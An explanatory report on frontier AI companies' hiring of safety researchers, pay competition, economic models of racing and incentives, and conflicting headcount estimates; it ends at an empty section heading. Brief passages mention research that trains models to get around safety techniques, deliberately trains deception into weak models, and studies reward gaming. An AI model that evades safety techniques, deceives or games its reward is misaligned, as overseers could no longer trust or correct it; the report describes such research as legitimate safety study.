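# Hiring of safety researchers by frontier AI companies and the effect of talent competition on safety work

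## What safety researchers do and who employs them

Frontier AI companies train models that are the most capable available or close to it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). Many of their researchers do capabilities research, which makes models more powerful or more useful. Others do safety research, which is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and auditors also do safety work but don't build frontier models. These outside organisations often want to hire the same people as the companies.

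### The jobs

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Anthropic's undated job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes work that might include training a language model to get around the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well it does so.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without its source code. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists among its projects a system for collecting petabytes of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

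Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do great damage, for instance with a pathogen. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* builds and refines such tests. Researchers also develop safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* designs prevention, monitoring and enforcement meant to keep people from using the company's models for serious cyberattacks, and must weigh how much each measure slows the product, weakens the model or intrudes on users' privacy.

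A few safety jobs do not require engineering skills. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a philosopher's move from a grant-making organisation to a job helping to design the character and written constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model.

Safety operations cover the day-to-day work of setting content policy, monitoring abuse and enforcing the rules. The team described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* enforces the company's policies and guards its platform against misuse. In 2026 Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent such misuse, including specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. An analyst of this kind reads real exchanges with the model and quickly judges, for example, whether a question about oxidisers comes from a chemistry student or from someone building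 a bomb.

By comparison, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is a capabilities job. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. The engineer compares the efficiency of different model designs and spreads training runs over thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the computing.

### Where the borders blur

The longest-running dispute over what counts as safety research is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training pushes the original model towards answers the reward model scores highly. This makes the model less likely to abuse its user or explain how to hurt someone, and also makes it a much better product. A safety technique is said to have "spillover" when it makes models more useful or speeds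 up their development. RLHF has so much spillover that people in the field disagree about whether developing it was safety research at all.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case that RLHF was safety work. It divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (work that checks whether those methods succeed), and places RLHF under alignment capabilities. It argues that later techniques built on RLHF and that better-behaved models can help with alignment research. Developers may also invest more in alignment if they see that it makes models more valuable.

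If alignment work pays for itself, as that last argument implies, a company has reason to do it for the revenue. Assigning another researcher to it is then only weak evidence of how much the company would spend on safety work that loses money.

Recruiters do not sharply separate safety work from capabilities work either. Anthropic wants the person it hires as *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* to improve "both model capabilities and safety". It has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on a single evaluation platform that serves both purposes.

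All this makes safety researchers hard to count. OpenAI puts its cybersecurity researcher in a division named Safety Systems. But its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, who leads attempts to get dangerous biological help from models, belongs to Intelligence and Investigations, alongside the staff who look for abuse. Anyone counting by team name rather than by task would probably miss the biosafety specialist. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but the figure does not separate researchers from enforcement analysts. A company's safety share, the fraction of its staff, open posts or computing power that goes to safety research, can therefore vary a good deal with the definition used.

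### Same skills, few people, few employers

An engineer who can run experiments on large models can usually do so for either safety or capabilities research. The overlap in skills is visible in the companies' job advertisements, where most of the technical terms name standard tools: PyTorch is a software library for building neural networks, Kubernetes manages computing jobs across many machines, and the transformer is the network design behind modern language models.

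| Post | Kind of work | Skills the company asks for or prefers | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pre-training | Capabilities | Python, PyTorch, GPUs, Kubernetes, transformers, reinforcement learning | Build interactive visualisations of attention patterns in a model |
| Anthropic, interpretability | Safety | Python, GPUs or PyTorch, transformers, large distributed systems | Build an interactive visualisation of attention between tokens |
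| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | Machine-learning engineering, language models, reinforcement learning, Kubernetes | Test whether AI systems that debate each other can be supervised |
| OpenAI, cyber misuse | Safety | PyTorch or TensorFlow, transformers, fine-tuning of language models | Stress-test safeguards against new kinds of attack |

A transformer uses attention to relate each piece of text, or token, to the others, so the two visualisation projects are nearly the same task. Anthropic also keeps a general research-engineer advertisement permanently open and considers applicants for whichever team their skills suit. The alignment post demands little safety-specific background, as Anthropic looks for "some familiarity" with technical safety research. The pre-training job is harder to get on paper, because its listed qualifications include a master's degree or doctorate, while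 the alignment job requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

These advertisements come from just two companies and describe the candidates employers hope to find. They don't show how well a pre-training engineer would choose which safety problems to work on. Still, they explain why a safety team competes for staff with its own company's capabilities team as well as with rival firms. A safety researcher who is bored or short of computing power can move to capabilities work without retraining. The expertise of enforcement analysts and philosophers has no obvious use in pre-training, so the bidding for machine-learning engineers probably affects them less directly.

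Few people have these skills at the highest level, and Fortune (2025) described demand for leading researchers as having massively outpaced supply. Even fewer employers can offer them frontier models to work on. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that safety research needs such models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, some techniques work only on large models, and researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. It also argued that interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require more than querying somebody else's model over the internet, so the organisation doing the research has to develop models itself.

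Anthropic is justifying its own existence with this argument, and its research plans weaken the argument somewhat. In the same statement, Anthropic reported interpretability results on small language models and proposed to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to be dangerous. An outside safety organisation could do a fair amount of that work, but it cannot easily offer access to the internals of the newest model. Only a handful of employers can offer researchers that access.

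### From two laboratories to a bidding war

Among today's frontier companies, the first to have safety groups were DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out practical research problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. A year later, researchers from both laboratories published a method for training systems on human preferences, from which today's RLHF developed. Anthropic's alignment job advertisement lists both projects and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as earlier work by its team, so from the start some of the people setting the safety agenda were also building the most powerful models.

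On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving, and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that Amodei left with his sister Daniela and a dozen other employees. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and its first funding round raised $124 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company.

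Accounts differ on why they left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, gives OpenAI's lack of focus on safety as part of Amodei's reason. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, the journalist Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for that explanation, but also found a struggle over who controlled the language-model projects and a series of personal slights. eWeek reports that Amodei would stay only if he could report directly to the board and never again work with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, and that OpenAI refused both conditions.

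Amodei's own explanation, in an interview covered by The Decoder, is that he had no technical disagreement with the leadership but had stopped trusting its sincerity. He also objected that the people at the top made the key decisions on safety studies and how to release models, so the dispute over control was partly about safety.

Because the founders' motives were so mixed, the founding of Anthropic is weak evidence that researchers change employers for the sake of safety. It clearly did add one more frontier company bidding for the same people. Anthropic also faced the pressures its founders had complained of. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that by February 2026 Amodei was admitting that the company struggled to balance safety against profit.

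Safety staff continued to move between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left for Anthropic in 2024 with a complaint about "shiny products" that Fortune quoted a year later. Pay for researchers jumped in 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Meta tried to hire leading researchers from OpenAI and other companies with offers that could exceed $100 million for the first year, which made it harder for the US government to recruit technical staff. Meta was recruiting people who build models, so any effect on safety teams would have been indirect, through the skills the two groups share.

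Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the hiring market in the summer of 2026. The leading companies were investing in one another and buying one another's services while they hired from the same small pool of researchers. Some researchers moved for money, or for shares in OpenAI or Anthropic ahead of a possible stock-market listing. Some expected AI to take over part of their work and wanted to sell their expertise while companies would still pay a premium for it. Researchers also cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. A source told Axios that Amodei was concerned that newcomers were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

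The churn interrupted the companies' projects, and they paid repeatedly to recruit or keep the same few people. It affected some companies more than others. In the third quarter of 2026, Google DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023, according to figures from the data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, had left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June.

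Staff whose skills are scarce can also put pressure on their employers without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies.

Axios' account of the talent wars covers top researchers in general and does not treat safety staff separately. The distinction would sometimes be hard to make. For example, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve later AI systems. OpenAI has also advertised a safety post on that subject.

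### Three separate questions

Arguments about this market tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

A growing safety team does not show whether competition for staff causes people, computing power and attention to move towards safety research or away from it. The company may have filled its safety posts with people who would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere. This is displacement, and it leaves the total number of people working on safety unchanged. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, for example, the company gained someone working on safety and a nonprofit lost one.

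The evidence on how frontier AI companies have staffed and equipped their safety teams consists of headcounts, computing budgets and the histories of particular teams. A company might treat its safety researchers well or badly for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

The pay, shares or promotion that researchers stand to gain or lose can affect whether they take a safety job, publish an awkward result or object to a product launch, even when headcounts stay the same.

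## How competition for staff can raise or lower safety work

Whether bidding for researchers adds to safety work depends on how companies decide whom to hire, where the hires come from and what they do after they join. Economists have models of each of these, most of which came from studies of banks, schools, hospitals and biology laboratories. Only the models of racing and one model of safety investment by companies that supply AI or build on it deal with AI directly.

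### Four meanings of "more safety work"

"More safety work" can mean more people in total doing safety research at companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. It can also mean that safety makes up a larger share of the work inside the companies, or that each researcher produces more, for instance because they have a better model to study or more computing power for experiments. Finally, it can mean more independence from the companies, so that more of the people judging a model are paid by someone other than its developer.

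These measures can move in opposite directions, so people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether safety work has grown. For example, a company with 100 safety researchers and 400 capabilities researchers might grow to 200 and 1,800. Its safety team would double, but safety researchers' share of the total would fall from 20% to 10%. If all 100 new safety researchers came from nonprofits, the total number of safety researchers across the field would not change, and fewer of them would be independent. Each recruit might still get more done than before, because the company can offer access to the internals of its newest model.

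### How a company divides its payroll

Suppose a company employs S safety researchers and C capabilities researchers. Together they bring it a yearly value V, which includes revenue, reputation, avoided fines and anything else its managers care about. A safety researcher costs p a year and a capabilities researcher costs q. Each extra hire of either kind adds less than the one before. A company that wants the most value after wages keeps hiring until two conditions hold:

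- ∂V/∂S = p, so the last safety hire adds as much value to the company as they cost.
- ∂V/∂C = q, so the last capabilities hire does the same.

A company with a fixed payroll can't always hire everyone who would be worth their salary. It divides the money between safety and capabilities staff so that the last dollar spent on each group brings in the same value, and every additional safety hire then leaves less money for capabilities staff.

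In a hypothetical example, a safety researcher costs a company $1 million a year. The company values its 100th safety researcher at $1.2 million, its 150th at $1 million and its 200th at $700,000, so it hires 150. If a bidding war raises the cost to $1.2 million, the team shrinks to 100. If instead a new law makes every safety researcher worth $300,000 more to the company, the team grows to 200. If both happen, the team grows to about 167. It is therefore impossible to tell from a rise in pay alone whether safety hiring will grow or shrink.

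Many engineers can do either safety or capabilities work, so whenever rivals raise pay for capabilities staff, a safety team must match at least part of the increase or lose people.

In the model, the 151st researcher might prevent $10 million of harm to the public each year, but the company does not hire them because the public doesn't pay it for that benefit. Managers who care about the public would count some of the benefit in V, but it is hard to tell from outside how much.

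### What makes a safety hire worth more

Customers give AI companies one reason to hire safety researchers. Businesses do not want the AI models they buy to insult their clients or leak their clients' data, so safety work that prevents this brings in revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier AI companies are such providers, although they also sell their own products.

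The effect of competition also depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in safety against many types of accident, but that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to understand catastrophic risks. This is what the payroll model predicts. Customers quickly notice a rude chatbot and can switch to a competitor, but they have little reason to pay extra for research on a disaster that may never happen.

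Law can fill some of that gap by making a company pay for harm to others or by requiring tests that somebody has to run. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that companies may have a profit motive for safety if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that racing may distort how they weigh that motive. Some of the staff a company hires to comply with a law may do safety operations or paperwork rather than research, so a legal duty can increase headcount more than research.

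A company may also hire safety researchers to improve its reputation among recruits. Suppose 500 capabilities researchers earn $1 million a year each and would accept 1% less to work for a company they consider responsible. A safety team that earns the company this reputation saves it $5 million a year. If a bidding war doubles the researchers' pay, the saving rises to $10 million. Competition for capabilities staff can then increase safety hiring, even though it also makes each safety researcher more expensive. The effect depends on whether recruits really choose employers this way, which has to be tested with evidence on actual job moves. Because the saving comes from looking responsible, a well-known safety team with little influence might save the company almost as much.

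### Fear of falling behind

In the payroll model, a company compares safety and capabilities one hire at a time. A company in a race also has to consider what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

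Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the solution takes only a few steps. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n for n teams. A team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, and therefore

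s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

When μ = 1 and two teams have an enmity of e = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For the two bitter rivals, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of two-thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or also its rival's. A researcher who changes employers takes some of this knowledge along, so staff turnover could raise the risk even if no safety jobs are lost. Adding teams can also raise the risk, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety. In that case only weak teams skimp,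 and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

The model does not include a labour market. It assumes that safety work always slows a team down, whereas RLHF made models both safer and more useful. It also assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, that they compete for a single prize, and that nobody can sue the winner. These assumptions fit a final race towards a decisive technology better than they fit companies that sell monthly subscriptions. The incentive to move one more engineer from safety work to faster development when a rival is close still applies to hiring.

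Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a related race among three companies. Each gains from finishing early and counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, they get through the critical period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen it to 69 months. Restraint by one company achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

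Gan holds safety effort fixed in the main analysis, so the model cannot show racing companies moving staff off safety work. In the model, raising the share of each company's computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race from 75% to 53.6%. The common rule lowers it to 4.1%. These results depend heavily on an assumption that safety research has steeply diminishing returns, with five times the computing power yielding only about 1.6 times as much learning. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their computing power into capabilities research. The results describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real company.

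Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If the supply of skilled researchers is close to fixed for a few years, staff could shift towards speed in the same way.

### Where the new hires come from

A company that decides to expand its safety team has to find people to hire. Economists use the elasticity of supply to measure how readily people enter an occupation. It is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to do the work for each 1% rise in pay.

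In an illustrative field of 1,000 safety researchers, companies create and fill 200 new safety posts, and pay across the field rises by 20%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the higher pay brings 100 new researchers into the field, an increase of 10%. The companies must fill the other 100 posts with people from other safety jobs. If the elasticity is 0, nobody enters the field and all 200 hires come from other safety jobs. If it is 1, 200 people enter, enough to fill every post.

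The table adds one more invented detail, that 600 of the original 1,000 worked at companies and 400 at outside organisations.

| Elasticity | New entrants | Posts filled by displacement | Total researchers | Left outside the companies | Companies' share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 300 | 73% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 1,200 | 400 | 67% |

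The share of safety researchers employed by the companies rises from 60% in every row, even when the hiring displaces nobody.

In a real market, the rise in pay and the number of posts would affect each other. If few people entered the field, companies would have to raise pay by more than 20% or leave posts empty. Training a researcher takes years, so the elasticity is probably low at first and higher later. A hiring round that empties nonprofits this year could also draw students into the field, but they would finish their degrees after the round is over. The example also gives everyone the same pay rise, but a nonprofit with a fixed grant may be unable to offer any.

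People who enter safety work also differ in what they add. A capabilities researcher who switches to safety adds one person to safety and removes one from capabilities, while a new graduate adds someone with less experience. If a company's safety team raises its offer and so keeps someone in safety who would have left for a better-paid capabilities job, safety also has one more person than it otherwise would have.

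Counting staff at individual employers can easily miss displacement. A nonprofit that loses a researcher to a company may hire a replacement from a university, which then hires from another university, and the loss becomes visible only when the last employer in the chain fails to fill its vacancy. The total number of researchers across the field is a better measure, but it leaves out changes in productivity, since a researcher who moves to a company may get more or less done there than before.

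### Taking less pay for work one believes in

People who care about what they work on may accept a lower salary, which would make safety teams cheaper to staff. This sacrifice is hard to measure by simply comparing salaries, because the best scientists often get both higher pay and more freedom.

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by comparing different offers to the same person. The survey covered 66 biologists, typically finishing a postdoctoral fellowship, who had received a total of 166 job offers. Across the sample, salary had almost no relation to whether the employer allowed scientists to publish. But among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publication paid about a quarter less.

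Stern describes two ways that freedom to publish could affect pay. Scientists may enjoy taking part in open science and accept lower salaries for it. Firms whose scientists publish may also hear of discoveries sooner, earn more from them and share the gain through higher salaries. The discount indicates that the first effect outweighed the second. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern excluded academic jobs, which differ most from company research. More than nine in ten offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends heavily on the few that didn't.

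These biologists were not choosing between safety and capabilities research, but if AI researchers have a similar taste for safety work, p is lower than q for the same person, and a company can afford a larger safety team than its pay for capabilities staff would suggest. Managers would also have a financial reason to preserve the freedoms that safety researchers value, since removing one would mean paying them more. Stern's model cannot provide an elasticity for the example above, because it assumes that each scientist supplies a fixed amount of labour whatever the wage.

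Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model how sharing an organisation's mission affects a worker's pay and effort. The worker's effort determines the probability that a project succeeds, but the employer cannot observe that effort directly. A worker who shares the mission gets satisfaction from success in addition to any bonus, and chooses effort equal to the sum of the two. If the worker has no good alternative, the employer's best bonus is half of how much more it values success than the worker does, or zero if the worker values success more.

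Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker who values success at 0.2 gets a smaller bonus, 0.2, but supplies more effort, 0.4. Competition helps here by matching people with employers whose mission they share, which raises output per person without adding anyone to the field.

In the model, competition can also raise pay at mission-driven employers. When profit-seeking employers become productive enough, mission-driven employers have to match their offers, minus a discount for the satisfaction staff get from mission-driven work. A nonprofit safety group would therefore face higher costs when frontier companies raise pay, even if none of its researchers left.

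Besley and Ghatak also discuss "mission drift". An employer that may later abandon its mission has trouble recruiting people who believe in it, and can discourage those it already employs. They suggest a board of trustees as one safeguard. This is directly relevant to frontier companies, which recruit safety researchers partly by appealing to a mission and also answer to investors.

However, they assume that employers can see exactly how motivated each person is, that all workers are equally able, and that there are exactly as many motivated workers as mission-driven jobs. These assumptions favor competition, and the last one rules out the shortage of motivated workers that causes displacement.

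### Bonuses and work that is hard to measure

A company can keep the same safety researchers and still get less safety work from them if it rewards them for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain this effect in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher spends more time on the tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which tests cannot measure.

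In the most extreme version of their model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Any bonus for the measured task draws all of the worker's attention to it, so the best contract is a flat salary, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

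Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who can split tasks between two people should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to the other, with strong incentives only for the first. This is an argument for AI companies to have a separate safety team on flat pay, because benchmark scores are easy to reward but prevented disasters can't be counted. A job that combines capabilities and safety, such as Anthropic's reward-models position, is harder to design well. Sometimes the tasks can't be split. A researcher preparing a model for release can trade care for speed, much as a factory worker can.

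*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains why competition for talent may stop companies from offering flat pay, even if flat pay works better. In its model, workers also divide their effort between a measurable task and an unmeasured one, and they do the unmeasured one only out of personal conviction. Some workers are more talented at the measurable task, but employers cannot tell which ones. A higher fixed salary attracts everyone, while a higher bonus for the measurable task appeals most to workers who expect to earn it. Competing firms therefore raise bonuses beyond the level that balances the two tasks.

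In the simplest version of their model, a worker puts effort a into the unmeasured task and b into the measured one, and the total strain is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. The last term means that work on either task makes the other more tiring. Out of conviction, the worker values each unit of unmeasured effort at 0.5. A bonus rate of 0.5 leads to effort of 0.33 on each task. At a bonus rate of 0.8, measured effort rises to 0.73 and unmeasured effort falls to 0.13. Total effort has gone up, and the worker would look more productive on every figure the employer collects.

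Bénabou and Tirole were thinking of banks. They quote Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, on why a bank that did not copy its rivals would suffer: "the people are going to leave my place and go someplace else". They also cite research on two episodes of American bank deregulation, in which more competition raised variable pay and lowered fixed pay.

Too little competition is also harmful. A single dominant employer sets bonuses too low for less talented workers, to avoid overpaying the talented ones. The combined gains to workers and firms are greatest at some intermediate level of competition. A cap on bonuses can correct for too much competition, unless firms find a worse way to compete for the same people.

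Bénabou and Tirole's pessimistic result depends on companies bidding over differences in talent that they can't see. If employers can see how talented people are, competition changes only fixed salaries and not the balance of effort. The problem may therefore be smaller for researchers with famous papers, who are easy to judge, than for people whose best work stayed inside a company. If workers are equally talented but differ in conviction, Bénabou and Tirole find that competition is either helpful or neutral. Safety researchers surely differ in both talent and conviction, so how far the result applies to AI depends on which difference companies are bidding over.

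### Predictions that data could test

1. If entry outweighs displacement, the number of safety researchers at companies and outside organisations combined will rise by more than half the number of company posts added. If displacement dominates, outside organisations will shrink or leave vacancies open while company teams grow.
2. If researchers pay for the chance to do safety work, a person with two otherwise similar offers will find the safety job paying less than the capabilities job. Equal offers would count against a discount.
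3. If reputation attracts recruits, a company that publicly loses safety staff will afterwards find capabilities researchers harder or more expensive to hire, compared with its rivals.
4. If fear of falling behind matters, safety's share of staff or computing power will drop when a close rival pulls level or ahead. A steady share through such episodes would weaken the racing account.
5. If companies hire mainly for private benefit, their safety posts will cluster around harms that customers notice or laws punish, with fewer on catastrophic risks that fall on everyone.
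6. If bidding for talent distorts effort, companies that compete hardest for staff will tie more pay to measurable results, and their safety researchers will spend less time on work that produces none.

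## How many people work on safety at the leading companies

To test several of these predictions, we would need to know how many safety researchers each company employs, and the companies have said little about that. Most available figures come from outsiders, including a newspaper columnist, a forum writer using a spreadsheet, and people who sort through job advertisements. Figures for OpenAI range from 15 to 650.

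### Two outside counts

The claim that safety staff make up 3.4% of the workforce at the leading companies comes from a Bloomberg column published on 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which describes its count as a rough estimate. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, reports that about 373 people work full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat, the column doesn't specify how it counted staff or what it means by "safety", so the 373 could include people who moderate content or write policy as well as researchers.

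Mentat also mentions reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson used those figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. OpenAI had approximately 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post critical of the companies, so 200 would be 4.4% of its staff. Safety staff would be at most 2.7% of the other three companies' combined workforce. Anthropic's own share could still be higher than OpenAI's. It had about 1,500 employees according to the same post, so if 100 of the 170 worked there, its share would be 6.7%.

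*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that in September 2025 there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research worldwide and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-timers. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which together make up 15% of the technical total. The non-technical list gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind another 10 each. xAI is on neither list.

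McAleese counted 85 technical researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, while Olson counted about 370 safety staff. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 and Olson roughly 200. The counts are half a year apart, and the team could not plausibly have grown thirteenfold through hiring in that time, so most of the difference must come from whom each of them included.

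McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. For the large companies, the guess relied on their research agendas and publications, and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This method misses people whose work is unpublished. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as describing a "chilling effect" on staff there who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, a count based on publications would be too low for OpenAI in particular.

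Readers of the post soon objected to the company figures. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few safety staff, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese conceded that the figures might be too low, because both companies had grown quickly and many employees might work on safety some of the time. For example, if 300 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 30 FTEs, as many as McAleese estimates for all of Google DeepMind, and none of them would appear in the spreadsheet.

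In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for that year had risen above 100. Another reader argued that if every update finds people who had already been in the field for years, the newest figure is probably too low as well. The reader suggested an undercount of 50–100%, which would put the technical total for 2025 at roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from a change in the model. The old model started each organisation with one person and grew it steadily, while the new one uses today's headcount for every year since the organisation was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded.

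An academic in the field objected on a second forum that McAleese had counted people who work at safety organisations, so the count missed researchers who do the same work without using the label and included some employees who do other things. McAleese agreed. The two posted versions also differ slightly, at 604 and 620 active technical FTEs, and a reader found one nonprofit listed twice.

These corrections would close only part of the gap with Olson's count. Doubling McAleese's figures for the three companies gives 170, still less than half of 370. The rest of the difference is probably people whom Olson counted as safety staff but McAleese would not have counted as full-time safety researchers.

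### What the companies have said

A much larger figure for OpenAI, 650 safety researchers in December 2025, has also circulated but should be discarded. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers*, an automated check of the claim against its source, marks it unverifiable. According to the source, the sizes of the safety teams "weren't disclosed". The source mentions about 1,000 employees in applied engineering, scaling and safety who received retention bonuses, but doesn't split them by department.

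| Figure for OpenAI | Source | Who is included | Share of 4,500 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | McAleese, September 2025 | Full-time technical safety researchers, judged from public information | 0.3% |
| 25 | McAleese, September 2025 | The same, plus 10 people in governance | 0.6% |
| About 200 | Mentat, March 2026 | "Safety" staff, undefined | 4.4% |
| 650 | Claim checked by Longterm Wiki | Supposedly safety researchers; no support in the cited source | 14% |

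The last column uses OpenAI's approximate headcount in March 2026 throughout, so it slightly understates the shares for 2025, when the company was smaller.

Anthropic has at least given an order of magnitude. It told Axios in July 2026 that hundreds of its people are dedicated to safety, which means at least 200 and presumably fewer than 1,000. Published figures for its total staff also vary widely. Besides the 1,500 from March, Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic* for The Information gives around 3,000 on 18 May, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives roughly 5,000 at the beginning of June. Safety staff would make up 4% of the company if they numbered 200 out of 5,000, and 30% if they numbered 900 out of 3,000.

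Anthropic can't have more than tripled its staff in under three months, so at least one of the totals was out of date or wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported in November that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median employee tenure at Anthropic at about nine months. Half of the November staff had therefore already been there in February. If Anthropic had 5,000 or more employees in November, it must have had at least 2,500 in February, plus anyone who left in between. The 1,500 figure was therefore probably out of date when people quoted it in March.

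Outdated headcounts can also distort other ratios, such as revenue per employee. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic had $6.6 million in revenue per employee. The data firm behind the comparison divided the last twelve months' revenue by the most recently reported annual headcount. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, the result depends heavily on when its staff were last counted. The share of staff working on safety is unreliable for the same reason if the safety count comes from this month's website and the total from last year's accounts.

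### What job advertisements add

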